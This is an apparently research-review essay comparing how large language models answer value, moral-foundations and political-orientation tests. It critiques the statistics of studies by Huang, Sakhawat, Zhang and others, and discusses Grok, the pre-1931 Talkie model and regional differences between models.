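Each person answered about 107 scenarios. Nine of the ten models answered all 15,000 questions, and Grok 4, which is slow and expensive to run, answered a tenth of them. If a respondent chooses a value at rate $p$ over $n$ questions, the standard error of that rate is roughly

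$$e=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a rate of 10%, this error is 2.9 percentage points for a person and 0.24 for a model (0.77 for Grok 4). Much of the models' error is common to all of them because they answered the same questions, while the people answered random samples of the questions.

Errors of this size lower correlations. Suppose two respondents have exactly the same priorities, and that their true rates for the ten values have a variance of $V$. If their errors are independent, the correlation one should expect to observe is about

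$$r\approx\frac{V}{V+e^2}$$

| Spread of the true rates (standard deviation) | Two identical people | Two identical models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 5 points | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 8 points | 0.88 | 1.00 |

So two people with identical values would typically look much less alike on this test than two models with identical values. People are also less consistent. When participants saw five of their scenarios again with the options reordered, they made the same choice only 69% of the time. The PVQ comparison has a similar flaw, because a person fills it in once, while each model's score averages 50 runs (ten for each of five wordings of the instructions).

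Sampling error alone would very rarely produce a correlation of −0.79 between two people with the same priorities, so some of the participants must really have disagreed. But comparing the models' range of 0.99 to 1.00 with the participants' range of −0.79 to 0.98 exaggerates the difference by an unknown amount. It would be easy to run a fairer test on the published data by drawing 107 questions at random for each model, recalculating the correlations and comparing them with the human ones. The table suggests that the correlations for many pairs of models would then fall well below 0.9.

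The same problem affects the plot in which Huang and colleagues project people and models onto two principal components. The people spread over a wide area and the models form two compact groups, but each human point is based on about 107 answers and each model point on hundreds or thousands. The two groups of models are more informative, because they divide by the subject of the post and not by developer or country. One contains the answers about relationships and ethics, and the other contains the answers about careers, money and education.

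### The average person and the options on offer

Averaging the 47 people removes most of the sampling error, since the average is based on about 5,000 choices. It also removes individual differences. This average correlates with the average of the models at 0.99 on the scenarios and 0.91 on the PVQ. With people averaged this way, the models are about as close to the average American in the sample as they are to one another.

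One explanation is that models learn the most common human priorities and follow them more consistently than any individual does. Another is that some of the actions offered in a question are better advice than others, which affects the choice regardless of values. In the case of the father and the new partner, most people would probably propose a meeting, whatever their values, because reminding an ex-partner of family traditions is an odd response to a quarrel about a bouncy castle. If the tradition option is often the awkward one, both people and models will rarely choose it.

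One can write respondent $m$'s rate for value $v$ as

$$c_{mv}=b_v+u_{mv}$$

where $b_v$ is the part that all respondents share and $u_{mv}$ is what is peculiar to respondent $m$. A correlation of 0.99 between models implies that the peculiar part varies about a tenth as much as the shared part (in standard deviations). That is a strong result, but $b_v$ includes both shared values and the quality of the options, and the correlation can't separate them.

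Huang and colleagues checked the options in two ways. Four of the models showed no systematic preference between actions written by GPT-4o and by Qwen, so models do not appear to favour a particular writer's prose. Two experts also tried to identify the action that expressed a given value in a sample of 50 questions, and were right 91% of the time. Neither check shows that the actions for the ten values were equally attractive. To test that, researchers could ask people to rate how sensible each action is, without mentioning values, and then see whether the models still agree among equally rated options. They could also have people write the options, because GPT-4o and Qwen are both among the ten models tested.

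Participants given the same kind of options chose differently, which is some evidence that the options don't fully determine the answers. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the disagreement remains after correcting for sampling error.

### The weak link between stated and chosen values

A respondent's PVQ profile is a poor guide to the same respondent's choices. The correlation is 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, and Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap". The difference between the two correlations isn't meaningful, because each is calculated over only ten values. A rough 95% interval is −0.39 to 0.79 for models and −0.30 to 0.83 for people.

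GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's questionnaire profiles correlate at more than 0.85, but the typical model's questionnaire profile correlates with its own scenario profile at only 0.32. The choice of test affects a profile far more than the choice of developer does. One would expect this if each test has its own obvious answers and capable models find them, but it would not happen if each model had one set of priorities that came through on any test.

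A second data set supports the same conclusion. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a benchmark called STONIC, which used the PVQ-40 and several kinds of scenario on 35 configurations of openly available models. Across 14 cases, the median rank correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its own free-text responses to situations was 0.04.

Huang and colleagues also asked four models to choose the action that best fitted a named value, and they were right 88.7% of the time. When the models were told to act as a person who strongly holds that value, accuracy fell, most for Gemini (by 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement). The researchers interpret this as resistance to playing a role. But a person who strongly values achievement would not choose the most ambitious action in every situation, such as a family argument, so some of the answers counted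 as errors may portray that person accurately.

### Which values the models share

*Value Portrait*, a test with different items, gives a similar ranking for a much larger set of models. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built it from 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, Reddit or an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. An average of 46 people rated each reply for how similar it was to their own thoughts, and also filled in a 21-item PVQ. If people who scored high on benevolence tended to agree with a reply, it became a benevolence item. The 44 models then rated the same replies on the same six-point scale.

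Most of the models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on power, achievement and tradition. The bottom three are the same as on the PVQ-40, and benevolence and self-direction are near the top in both. Security replaces universalism in the top group here, and universalism is roughly neutral.

This difference may come from how Han and colleagues selected items. They looked for correlations above 0.3 in absolute size between 520 replies and ten values. With 46 raters, about 4% of those 5,200 correlations, or some 220, would be that large by chance. They found 549, so up to 40% of the links between replies and values could be accidental. If a few sensible, well-written replies ended up among the security items by accident, nearly every model would score high on security.

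In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a very different ranking. They asked 106 models questions based on the World Values Survey, 150,000 times per model, and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They scored about 95,000 people who had taken the survey in the same way. Nine of the 12 models they class as closed and describe in detail, including all six GPT models, have stimulation as their highest value. Achievement, which is near the bottom in both of the other studies, is among the top three values for several models, including GPT-4o and both Claude models.

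The conflict most likely comes from converting one survey to the other. Zhang and colleagues' scoring ranks universalism, power and conformity as people's top three values worldwide, but research with Schwartz's own questionnaires consistently finds that people rate power low. Their description of human types is also inconsistent. In the text, the most common type scores high on stimulation and self-direction, but in the accompanying table its top three values are power, universalism and conformity. If the scores put people's values in the wrong order, the order they give for models is not reliable either. The distances between models and people are somewhat more reliable, since any error in the conversion applies to both.

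Six models from different developers all rated violations of care and fairness (the individualizing foundations) as worse than violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, entered 90 Moral Foundations Vignettes into the public chat windows of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3, five times each. On a scale from 0 to 4, the gap between the two groups of foundations ranged from 0.53 points for Grok to 0.93 for Claude. Fairness violations had the highest average rating (2.86) and disloyalty the lowest (1.50), although the paper's discussion gives liberty as the lowest.

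This study had no human participants, so some of the gap could arise because the unfair acts in the vignettes are worse than the disloyal ones. Kirgis compared models with an American sample and found that larger models judged disloyalty more mildly than people did, which suggests that the vignettes are not the whole explanation.

### How far apart the answers are

A correlation between profiles ignores how high or extreme the answers are. Two studies measure distance instead, and their models look less uniform.

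Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, 20 times each, and compared each model's most frequent answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The questions include 21 from the PVQ. For person $p$ and model $m$, the alignment score is

$$A_{pm}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\left(1-\frac{|a_{pq}-a_{mq}|}{R_q}\right)$$

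where $a_{pq}$ and $a_{mq}$ are the two answers to question $q$, $R_q$ is the number of options and $Q$ is the number of questions. On the questions that all the models answered, the average scores fall into two groups. Claude Opus 4.7 has 0.745, Mistral's large model 0.708, Claude Opus 4.6 0.703 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.699. The other six are all between 0.581 and 0.611: two GPT models, two DeepSeek models, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at two levels of reasoning effort.

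These scores compare models with people, but they also set a minimum for how much the models differ from one another. The distance between two models' answers must be at least the difference between their distances from the same person's answers. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 differ by 0.164 in alignment, so their answers must differ on average by at least 16% of the number of options, which would be about one point per question on the six-point PVQ scale. The high correlations in Huang and colleagues' study are compatible with this because they don't measure such gaps.

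A model can get a higher alignment score by giving moderate answers, without having more human values. If people's answers were spread evenly over five options, a model that always chose the middle option would score 0.76, and a model that always chose one end would score 0.60. The actual scores cover almost exactly this range. The Claude models may be closer to Europeans mainly because they give more moderate answers.

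Zhang and colleagues, using a different survey and different scoring, also place Claude closer to people than GPT and DeepSeek are. On their measure, the average distance between people is 0.527. The models they class as closed are on average 0.984 from the human mean, but Claude Opus 4.6 is only 0.608 away and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 0.643 away. The six GPT models are between 0.95 and 1.14 away, and DeepSeek is 0.92 away. Both studies' measures penalize extreme answers, and neither result shows whether Claude's priorities are different.

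Zhang and colleagues stress that the models cluster tightly, at or beyond the edge of the range of human values. They show this with plots made by UMAP, which keeps similar points together on a plane but does not preserve the distances between groups. Better evidence is that most of the models are further from the nearest country than any two countries are from each other. They also report that half of the models they describe vary less than the population of any country, but this compares the variation in one model's repeated answers with the variation among thousands of different people. One person who took the survey many times would probably also vary less than a country.

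The models in both studies lean in the same direction. Wightman and colleagues found that the models' answers were closer to those of richer and more educated people, and of people in the more Western countries of Europe, than to other people's answers.

### Models in the role of other countries

Models could also be homogeneous in the sense that each gives the same answers whoever it is supposed to represent. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) tested this with the MFQ-2, a 36-item revision of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that replaces fairness with equality and proportionality. He told six openly available models, one small and one large from each of Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen family, to answer as people from 19 countries, with 50 runs per country.

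Münker concludes that the models flatten moral differences between cultures, but they do so to very different degrees. The country made a statistically significant difference on 34 of the 36 items for Qwen 2.5 7B, but on only 2 for Mistral 7B. Mistral's result isn't necessarily a sign of uniform morals, since its answers may have been too erratic for a difference between countries to show.

The models also differ widely in how well they match people from the countries studied. Münker's measure of the gap averages 0.817 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.487 for Mistral 7B. He calls it a mean absolute difference, but some entries are above 4, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5. It may instead be a sum over several foundations, though it can still be used to compare models. Larger models don't consistently match people better. Mistral's large model does far better than its small one,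 but Qwen's large model does slightly worse than its small one. The figures also don't clearly support his conclusion that the models represent Western countries best, since the average gap is 1.57 for the five European countries and 1.42 for the five African ones. Japan has by far the largest gap, at 2.97.

### Outliers and lasting differences

Gemini is the most frequent outlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro stands apart from the other models on the PVQ in Huang and colleagues' study and is the furthest from people in Zhang and colleagues' study (1.505, nearly three times the average distance between people). It also had one of the lowest scores on the Pinocchio dimension. Yet it agrees with the other models almost perfectly on the Reddit scenarios. It therefore seems to differ from them when it answers rating scales about itself or its opinions, but not when it makes choices for other people.

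Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and smaller relative, gave the mildest ratings in the study by Oliver and colleagues, averaging 2.10. DeepSeek V3 gave the most severe, averaging 2.69, and the other four models averaged between 2.26 and 2.29. Gemini was also the least consistent from one run to the next. Its agreement between runs on the loyalty vignettes was only 0.05 on a measure with a maximum of 1, so its loyalty ratings are almost no evidence of a stable tendency.

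Multidimensional scaling of the six models gives a first dimension, from severe to permissive, that accounts for 69% of the variation. This is weak evidence of a dominant factor, because a large first dimension is easy to get with only six models. The dimension mostly reflects differences in strictness, and the models' priorities among the moral foundations are more alike than their average ratings. Their ratings are closest on care and fairness and differ most on sanctity, which DeepSeek rates at 2.92 and Gemini at 2.36.

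Small models fit the common pattern less well. Han and colleagues found that the smaller models in a family give nearly the same score to every value, while larger ones have pronounced preferences. The smaller open models in Zhang and colleagues' study are scattered at distances of 0.41 to 1.15 from the human mean. The weaker fit is partly statistical, because the true differences between values are small in a flat profile, so $V$ in the formula above is small and random error has more influence on the correlation with any other profile. Even so, claims about near-perfect agreement apply mainly to large, recent models like the ten that Huang and colleagues chose. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may be another group with its own profile. Han and colleagues found that o1-mini and o3-mini score higher on benevolence than OpenAI's other models.

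The remaining differences between large models are small on some tests, but not random. The models Kirgis tested cluster by developer. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models choices between two defensible courses of action and scored their answers on the two axes used to map countries in the World Values Survey. Changing the role, the topic, the language or the randomness setting could move a model's score by more than a fifth of the scale, yet the models stayed in much the same order. For instance, a model that is more secular than another in English will probably be more secular in Russian too, even if both models' answers change.

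## The shared left-libertarian lean in political tests

Models from different developers also lean the same way on policy questions. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models from 14 developers the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values tests, ten times each. SapplyValues has 46 statements and splits its social axis in two, scoring support for state authority and cultural conservatism separately. 8Values has 70 statements and four axes: economic, diplomatic, government (liberty against authority) and society (progress against tradition).

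On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models (96.2%) have an average position that is economically left and socially libertarian. The exception is Cohere's Command R, which is economically left but 0.58 points into the authoritarian side. Its score varies by more than that from run to run (a standard deviation of 0.78), so it is better described as central than as authoritarian. The paper's abstract gives 96.3%, which would fit 26 of 27 models, but its detailed results agree with 25 of 26. Sakhawat and colleagues also report a count of 31 out of 33, which adds the seven models from a second experiment. At least two models appear in both groups, so that count includes some models twice.

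### How answers become a position

The Political Compass does not publish its scoring key, so Sakhawat and colleagues entered each model's answers on the test's website and copied the coordinates it returned. Each axis runs from −10 to 10.

Tests in the 8Values tradition are easier to follow. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, used one with 70 items. An answer counts from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and each item has a weight on one or more axes. If $x_j$ is the answer to item $j$ and $w_{ja}$ is that item's weight on axis $a$, a score from 0 to 100 is

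$$S_a=50\left(1+\frac{\sum_j w_{ja}x_j}{2\sum_j |w_{ja}|}\right)$$

A respondent who is neutral on every item scores 50. One who mildly takes the left-wing side of every economic item scores 75, and one who strongly takes that side scores 100. A model's distance from the centre therefore depends on both which side it takes and how strongly it words its answers.

To avoid the hidden key, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, had people and language models label the direction of each Political Compass proposition, then counted only whether a model agreed or disagreed:

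$$\text{score}=\frac{(\text{agree}_R-\text{disagree}_R)-(\text{agree}_L-\text{disagree}_L)}{2}$$

The terms are proportions of the answers to right-leaning ($R$) and left-leaning ($L$) propositions. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, so acquiescence cannot produce a lean by itself. All eight tested models were still economically left and socially libertarian, with economic scores from −0.57 to −0.92 on a scale that ends at −1. None was a Grok model. Three of the eight helped to label the propositions, although their labels agreed reasonably well with the human ones.

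A count of models per quadrant doesn't show how far each model is from the centre. In Sakhawat and colleagues' study, IBM's Granite 3.3, at (−1.9, −1.4), and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at (−6.5, −7.8), both count as left-libertarian, yet Gemini is more than four times as far from the centre. Grok 4 also counts as left, with an economic score of only −0.44.

The centre of the plane isn't the average opinion of any population either. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass to 100 people recruited online, grouped them by their moral views, and published the average positions of four overlapping groups of 30. All four averages are in the left-libertarian quadrant, between −3.0 and −4.4 on the economic axis and between −2.3 and −4.2 on the social axis. The average of the 26 models is (−3.7, −4.3). Paid online participants are not a representative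 sample, and the group averages hide how much individuals differ. Still, a position in this quadrant is not unusual enough to show that models have a politics of their own.

### Where the three tests disagree

The published averages of Sakhawat and colleagues make it possible to repeat the quadrant count for each test.

| Test | Economically left | On the liberty side | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
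| 8Values | 25 of 26 | 23 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| SapplyValues | 25 of 26 | 5 of 26 | 4 of 26 |

Of the 26 models, all but Grok 4 lean left economically on all three tests. All 26 are on the progressive side of the cultural axis in the two tests that have one. Whether the models lean libertarian depends on the test. SapplyValues places 21 of them on the side of state authority, though never by much more than two points out of ten.

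Sakhawat and colleagues attribute this to the Political Compass's social axis, which they conclude mainly measures cultural traditionalism. Across models, that axis has almost no correlation with SapplyValues' authority score (0.05) but a clear one with its progressivism score (−0.64). 8Values complicates this conclusion a little, because its liberty score correlates at −0.82 with the Political Compass social axis (negative because the two scales run in opposite directions). But the liberty score also correlates at 0.86 with 8Values' own measure of cultural progress, so it may not isolate views about the state either. "Left-libertarian" is therefore a fair label for where models land on the Political Compass, but "economically left and culturally progressive" is a safer description of their answers.

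The tests also agree less about which models are furthest left than about the shared direction. Models' average economic scores on the Political Compass and SapplyValues correlate at about 0.53, and at only 0.37 without Grok 4. In their second experiment, Sakhawat and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.82 between tests of the same trait across seven models. One of these, Grok 4.1 Fast, accounts for nearly three-quarters of the variance between the models on the Political Compass economic axis. An outlier that large can produce a high correlation even if the other six models are in no consistent order.

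### Stable positions along one diagonal

A model's position changes little when it takes the same test again. Sakhawat and colleagues measure this with

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variance between models}}{\text{total variance}}$$

which ranges from 0.88 to 0.96 across the nine axes of the three tests. These figures come from ten runs with an identical prompt. The second experiment tested wording. Seven models answered after ten different lead-ins, such as "What is your view on the following proposition". Model identity explained 96% to 99% of the variance on eight of the nine axes, and wording never more than 2%. On SapplyValues' authority axis, model identity explained only 73%, so the axis on which the tests disagree is also the one on which models' answers are least stable.

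This is solid evidence that the positions aren't random, but the ten lead-ins are nearly synonymous, and changing the answer format is a harder test. The size of $\eta^2$ also depends on what the researcher varies, because models have consistent default positions that change when they are instructed to adopt a persona. Bućan and colleagues kept the wording fixed and had seven models answer under 12 political personas and with no persona. The persona explained 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, while model identity explained less than 3% on each.

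The default positions themselves come close to a single line. Across the 26 averages, the economic and social scores on the Political Compass correlate at 0.65. Without Grok 4 the correlation is 0.84, and for two standardized axes with that correlation, the first principal component explains

$$\frac{1+0.84}{2}=92\%$$

of the variance. At one end are Command R and Granite, close to the centre, and at the other is Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apart from Grok, then, models that are further left are nearly always more libertarian too. This is a dominant factor in the sense used earlier, in a table with only two columns.

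The diagonal spread need not be ideological, since a habit of choosing the ends of the scale would also produce it. Models differ in how often they take a side. When Bućan and colleagues offered a neutral option and no persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose it for 81.6% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for 6.4%. Similarity between models from the same developer may also contribute, since eight of the 26 models come from OpenAI. Rescoring the answers as plain agreement or disagreement, as Löhr and colleagues do, would show how much of the diagonal remains.

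### People's judgements of slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) measured the lean using people's judgments instead of a scoring key. They collected 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, as an ordinary user would see them. More than 10,000 Americans then compared anonymized answers in pairs and judged their partisan slant, making 180,126 evaluations in total. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans both found nearly all the models biased towards Democratic views. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

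This is better evidence of a shared direction than another questionnaire would be, because it involves neither forced choices nor a scoring key. But the judgements are relative to American party politics, and an answer that sounds Democratic to Americans might sound centrist to Danes. The 12 remaining questions also suggest that the models agree more on some topics than others. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

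The participants' ranking of developers doesn't match the Political Compass results. They found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro is the furthest from the centre of all 26 models in Sakhawat and colleagues' study. The versions may differ, but results also conflict for a single version, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, gave seven models a dozen scales of political ideology and found no measurable lean in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Sakhawat and colleagues place at (−5.3, −5.6). Neuman and colleagues measured lean as the distance between a model's score and the same model's estimate of a typical American's score, so an error in the estimate changes the result. They found ChatGPT and Perplexity furthest left and the other four models mildly or moderately so. The overall lean is in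 the same direction under every method, but the order of the developers changes.

### Grok

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest exception, mostly on economics. Grok 4 is near the economic centre of the Political Compass and slightly to the right on SapplyValues and 8Values. Grok 4.1 Fast is clearly right of centre on the Political Compass, at 3.0. Bućan and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in May 2026 on an economic scale where scores below 50 are right of centre. It scored 45.8 and was the only one of seven models below 50.

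On SapplyValues, Grok 4 has the second-highest score for cultural progressivism among the 26 models (5.9) and by far the strongest opposition to state authority (−4.4, when no other model is below −0.5). On the diplomatic axis of 8Values, which runs from nation to world, it is the only model on the national side, though barely (48 out of 100). Its overall profile is libertarian in the American sense rather than conservative, favoring both free markets and personal freedom.

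A test based on role-play gives noisier results. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, tested eight models in 20 unfolding scenarios, such as a dispute over forming a union at work, and had three language models (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) score the values in the responses from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Claude was both a judge and one of the models tested. Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8. Its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average isn't significantly different from zero, but a rough 95% interval, from −22 to 7, excludes the averages of all the other models. The judges gave a deliberately balanced response 15.5, so zero isn't neutral on this scale. Relative to that response, Grok is about 23 points to the right, and Llama, the model furthest left, is about 23 points to the left.

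The newest studies examine Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government and had Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek rate their neutrality. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. Grokipedia was particularly favourable to economically right-wing politicians and unfavourable to socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia favoured. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) found that Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans are, on average, further to the right than Wikipedia's, while its biographies of Democrats show no shift.

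The encyclopedia's treatment of right-wing politicians fits Grok's economic scores, but its treatment of socially liberal politicians doesn't fit Grok's answers on culture, which are among the most progressive of any model. This mismatch could come from the sources and instructions xAI uses for the encyclopedia, or from a difference between how a model answers a test and how it writes. Either way, Grok is competitive with other models but lacks the economic half of the shared lean, so that half isn't an inevitable result of building a capable language model.

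### Whether moral and political answers form one bundle

Among Americans, putting care and fairness above the other moral foundations goes with being liberal. If models' answers were bundled in the same way, a change in a model's moral answers should change its political ones. Yuan and colleagues tested this on 12 models. They first showed a model a moral questionnaire with the answers filled in, so as to endorse or reject one value, and told the model that these answers described its own moral orientation. The model then took the Political Compass. The shift is its position after endorsement minus its position after rejection, averaged over the models:

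| Value | Economic shift (+ is right) | Social shift (+ is authoritarian) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 |
| Sanctity | +0.61 | +4.83 |
| Utilitarianism (judging acts by total benefit) | +2.35 | +1.95 |
| Deontology (judging acts by duties and rules) | −1.49 | −0.68 |

On average, every value moves the models either left and libertarian or right and authoritarian, but the ratio of economic to social movement varies. Care and fairness shift the economic score about 1.6 times as far as the social score. Authority and loyalty shift the economic score less than half as far as the social score, and sanctity hardly changes the economic score at all. Two overlapping patterns, one mainly economic and one mainly social, therefore describe the averages better than a single pattern, and they match the division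 between individualizing and binding foundations.

The size of the shifts is harder to interpret. Most of the models start out left and libertarian, so much of the shift for care could come from telling a model to reject care, a position almost nobody holds. The shifts for most values also grew when Yuan and colleagues asked the model to choose the answers that would appeal to a voter with the given moral views. For authority, the social shift rose from 6.80 to 9.28. This suggests that the models are applying what they have learned about which opinions people tend to hold together. Human participants who endorsed utilitarianism were further right and more authoritarian than those who rejected it, as in the models, and deontology showed the reverse. Yuan and colleagues do not report this comparison for the five moral foundations.

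Besides their main experiment, Bućan and colleagues wrote four personas that each combined an economic position with a view of government, including two unusual combinations, a left-wing authoritarian and a right-wing libertarian. Each model's four resulting positions formed a quadrilateral that covered between 13% and 39% of the plane. Six of the seven models came closer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners than to the other two, by 2.7 to 11.4 points on average. Grok 4.3 came about equally close to both pairs.

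When the personas combined economics with culture instead, all seven models, including Grok, came closer to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners. The personas also shifted the models' positions on axes that the instructions left out. For example, the authoritarian capitalist persona moved every model to the traditional side of the society axis without mentioning tradition.

The models also largely agree on which answers to change when they play an authoritarian or a free-marketeer. Under the most extreme personas of the main experiment, the rank correlation between two models' item-by-item changes averaged between 0.66 and 0.81.

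The test itself may partly explain why left and libertarian scores occur together. Many items in 8Values-style tests count towards more than one axis, so a single answer can move a respondent both left and towards liberty, and some combinations of scores are hard for anyone to get. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish this effect from a tendency in the models. Researchers could separate the two by using a questionnaire in which each item counts towards only one axis, or by giving the same personas to people, whose answers would be scored with the same weights.

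Both experiments show how a model's answers change under instruction, not how models differ by default. Studying default differences would require correlating moral profiles with political positions across many models. There are hints of a link. Kirgis found that larger models judge disloyalty and disobedience more mildly than smaller ones do. On the Political Compass, the smallest GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 models are closer to the centre than the larger versions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is closer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Grok 4, by default, combines the least left-wing economics of the 26 models with some of the most permissive answers on culture and state authority.

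## Comparing models trained on different texts

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of web text, so the models may have learned their shared answers from the same pages. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes modern models as closely related because they all learned from the web, directly or through text that other models wrote. It asks how much of what people think they know about language models is really about this one data set.

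If the explanation is right, models trained on different texts should answer differently. The ideal test would be to train two models from scratch on different texts, keep their size, design and post-training the same, and give both the same questionnaire. That is very expensive with large models, so most of the evidence comes from models that happen to have been trained on different texts, or from one model's answers in several languages.

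### A model trained on text from before 1931

In 2026 The Economist gave questions from the World Values Survey to 25 of the most capable models of the time. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes the article at length. The journalists placed each model on the two axes that researchers use to map countries. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" (an emphasis on economic security and safety) to "self-expression" (an emphasis on personal freedom). Most models landed in the secular, self-expressive corner with the Western democracies, usually further into it than those countries. Some went beyond Sweden, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

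The Economist also tested Talkie, which Levine and colleagues trained on English text published before 1931. Talkie rated God as extremely important, described itself as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain" and supported law and order more strongly than any of the frontier models. Mediafax reports that the dominant values in some Latin American and African countries are even more traditional than Talkie's answers.

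Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Its developers cut the text off at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. Their filter for later text is imperfect, so the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

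Levine and colleagues taught Talkie to answer questions in three stages:

1. They turned etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old works into pairs of instructions and responses, and trained the base model on them.
2. They generated new requests, such as to summarize a document, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's answers. Training then made the preferred kind of answer more likely. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
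3. They trained Talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

The second and third stages could bring in modern values. The developers accept that feedback from an AI judge inevitably makes the model's behaviour anachronistic, and an earlier 7-billion-parameter version answered in lists, like a web article, after the judging stage. But Claude's influence should make Talkie more like current models, so it probably doesn't explain the conservative answers and may have made them less conservative.

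The first stage is a bigger problem for the comparison. Using nineteenth-century books on manners to teach a model how to answer may make it more pious and deferential, whatever text it was pre-trained on. Talkie therefore differs from the frontier models in post-training as well as pre-training, and it is probably much smaller than most of them. The project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, talkie-lm, also offers a base model of the same design, trained with the same amount of computation but on modern web text. For a cleaner test, researchers could put this model through the same three stages and then give both models the survey.

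Talkie is good evidence that training text can greatly change a model's answers. It is much weaker evidence about the similarity between current models, because the text of the 1920s differs far more from the modern web than any two developers' collections of web pages differ from each other.

The Economist's map also shows differences between models that shared web text doesn't predict. As Tunguz describes the chart, GPT-4o, from San Francisco, and DeepSeek R1, from Hangzhou, nearly coincide. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash come from the same company but lie at opposite ends of the secular–traditional axis. Grok scores high on self-expression but gives unusually traditional answers. Common training text could explain why most models end up in one corner of the map, but not their positions within it.

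### Models from different parts of the world

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from the United States, Europe, China, Russia and the Middle East by asking them to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, rather than answer a questionnaire. The models wrote the descriptions in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. In a new conversation, the same model then read each description and judged what its writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. The researchers had tagged each person with political positions, such as a favourable or unfavourable view of the European Union. For each model in each language, they averaged the judgements of people who shared a tag, which produced 61 scores.

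In a PCA on these scores, the first component explains 54.7% of the variance and the second 11.3%. The first runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. It is a dominant factor, but each row of the table is one model in one language. Answers in English, French and Spanish lie towards the progressive end, and those in the other three languages towards the nationalist end. Much of the component may therefore describe how the same model's answers change between languages. Averaging over many people also removes noise, which raises the first component's percentage. Averaging each model's scores over its languages and repeating the PCA on the resulting 19 rows would test whether the models themselves differ along this line.

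The widest regional gap was between the models from Arab countries and all the others. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while the Arab models were relatively unfavourable. However, the Arab group has only two models, Jais (30 billion parameters) and Silma (9 billion), while several Western and Chinese models have more than 100 billion.

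Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The people the American models viewed more favourably were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models viewed more favourably were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The two groups of models differed in both language and country of origin, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

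The cause of the regional differences is also unsettled. Developers in different countries may train on different text, but they also make different choices in post-training and answer to different governments. Some of Buyl and colleagues' results suggest that developers' choices matter. The American models differ significantly from one another in how progressive their judgements are, and the Chinese models divide into those focused on international users and those focused on domestic ones. Companies in one country can draw on much the same text, so text alone probably doesn't explain these divisions.

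Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, asked models developed in China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, wrote shorter answers and made more errors. These gaps were smaller on less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu conclude that differences in technology and markets can't fully explain them.

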